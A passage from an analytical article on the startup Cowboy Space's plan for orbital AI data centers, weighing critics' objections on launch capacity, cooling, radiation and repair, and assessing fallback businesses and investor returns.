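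Early investors might profit even if the data centers never make money. If Cowboy Space lists on a stock exchange while enthusiasm is high, they can sell their shares to investors who expect the constellation to work, and those buyers would then bear most of the risk.

### The sceptics and the replies

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, said in February 2026 that there were not enough rockets to launch a million satellites, the number SpaceX had proposed, and that such plans were a long way from reality. He also cited the weight of server racks and the cost of launching them. Garman has a commercial interest in the question because Amazon Web Services rents out computing on the ground, but the launch figures support his objection. Amazon has since invested in Blue Origin, which plans orbital data centers of its own.

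Bhatt and Yaffe see the shortage as a reason to build a rocket. Yaffe told Woodburn that the "most efficient and most effective way" to put power for chips in orbit was for Cowboy Space to build its own vehicle. Their reply does not show that the company can build one cheaply or fly it every day.

Engineers' first objection is heat. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) questions whether large orbital data centers can be cooled and warns against basing policy on untested technology. Calculations for Big Iron suggest that cooling is possible with extra radiators, and Forethought estimates that cooling equipment would make up only 2 to 5 percent of an orbital data center's cost. Heat therefore seems to be more a problem of weight and design than a reason the business must fail.

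Radiation also looks more manageable than some critics suggest. Barclays assumed that orbital data centers need radiation-hardened chips with less than a hundredth of the performance of ordinary ones. But when Google's engineers tested one of the company's standard AI chips by firing protons at it, the chip's memory first showed irregularities at almost three times the dose they expected over five years in orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum. Radiation would corrupt roughly one answer in 3 million. The engineers considered that rate probably acceptable for inference but said the effect on training needed more study.

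Those results do not transfer directly to Cowboy Space. Google assumed an altitude of about 650 km, and Stampede would fly at 700 to 1,000 km, where the Earth's magnetic field traps more protons. More shielding would help, but Big Iron has little weight to spare.

Repair is the harder problem. Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6 percent of GPUs on the ground fail each year in ways that need a technician. They allow for 20 percent spare chips in orbit, which would add more than $6 million to each one-megawatt satellite. The investment newsletter Macro Notes says newer AI chips replace older ones every 12 to 18 months, while the satellites have to last five years. An owner on the ground can put new chips in the same building, but Cowboy Space would have to launch them with a new rocket stage, solar wings and radiators. Older chips can still be rented out, though usually for less each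 year.

On delays, Yaffe's best evidence is the combustion chamber test, and the company says it chose proven rocket designs to move quickly. But Yaffe conceded to Woodburn, "We just still have a lot of executing to do." The sceptics have the stronger case on cost and timing, but their case is weaker on physics, because Google's tests and the radiator calculations give no clear reason why a data center could not work in orbit.

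### If only part of the plan works

Cowboy Space could build a useful rocket and never finish Stampede. At ordinary computing rents, selling a flight might be a better business than launching its own satellite. If a customer paid $70 million, about the price of a Falcon 9 launch, Cowboy Space would get the money around the time of the flight and not have to buy chips. To earn as much from its own satellite after paying for the chips, it would need rent of about $26 million a year, more than twice the ordinary rate. That figure excludes the cost of the solar wings and operations, which would raise it.

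Selling twenty flights a year would bring in $1.4 billion, and investors could earn a good return from that. But Cowboy Space would be competing with SpaceX, Blue Origin, Rocket Lab and Stoke, and a rocket whose upper stage is also a data center might not be the cheapest way to launch an ordinary satellite. The company could remove the computing equipment and radiators for those flights, but it would then lose the weight savings that justify the design.

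Government computing needs fewer launches and may command higher prices. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, argues that the strategic value of orbital data centers may outweigh their extra cost, partly because they would be physically separate from other computers. Turyshev sees a credible early use in processing data that is already in space, which Cowboy Space plans to do for NOAA.

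The company can test that business with Reason-2 before Big Iron exists. But much of the work could run on 10-to-20-kilowatt satellites that other companies can launch, so a successful test would not show that Cowboy Space needs its own rocket.

Selling power looks like the smallest opportunity, because Stampede's orbits are not suited to beaming it to remote bases and few existing payloads could use a megawatt aboard a Big Iron stage.

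Any of these businesses could keep Cowboy Space operating and produce technology that a larger company might buy. The Series B investors could recover their money even in a sale for less than $2 billion if their shares carry the usual right to be repaid first. Later investors often negotiate the right to be paid before earlier ones, so each round that Cowboy Space needs for its rocket could weaken that protection.
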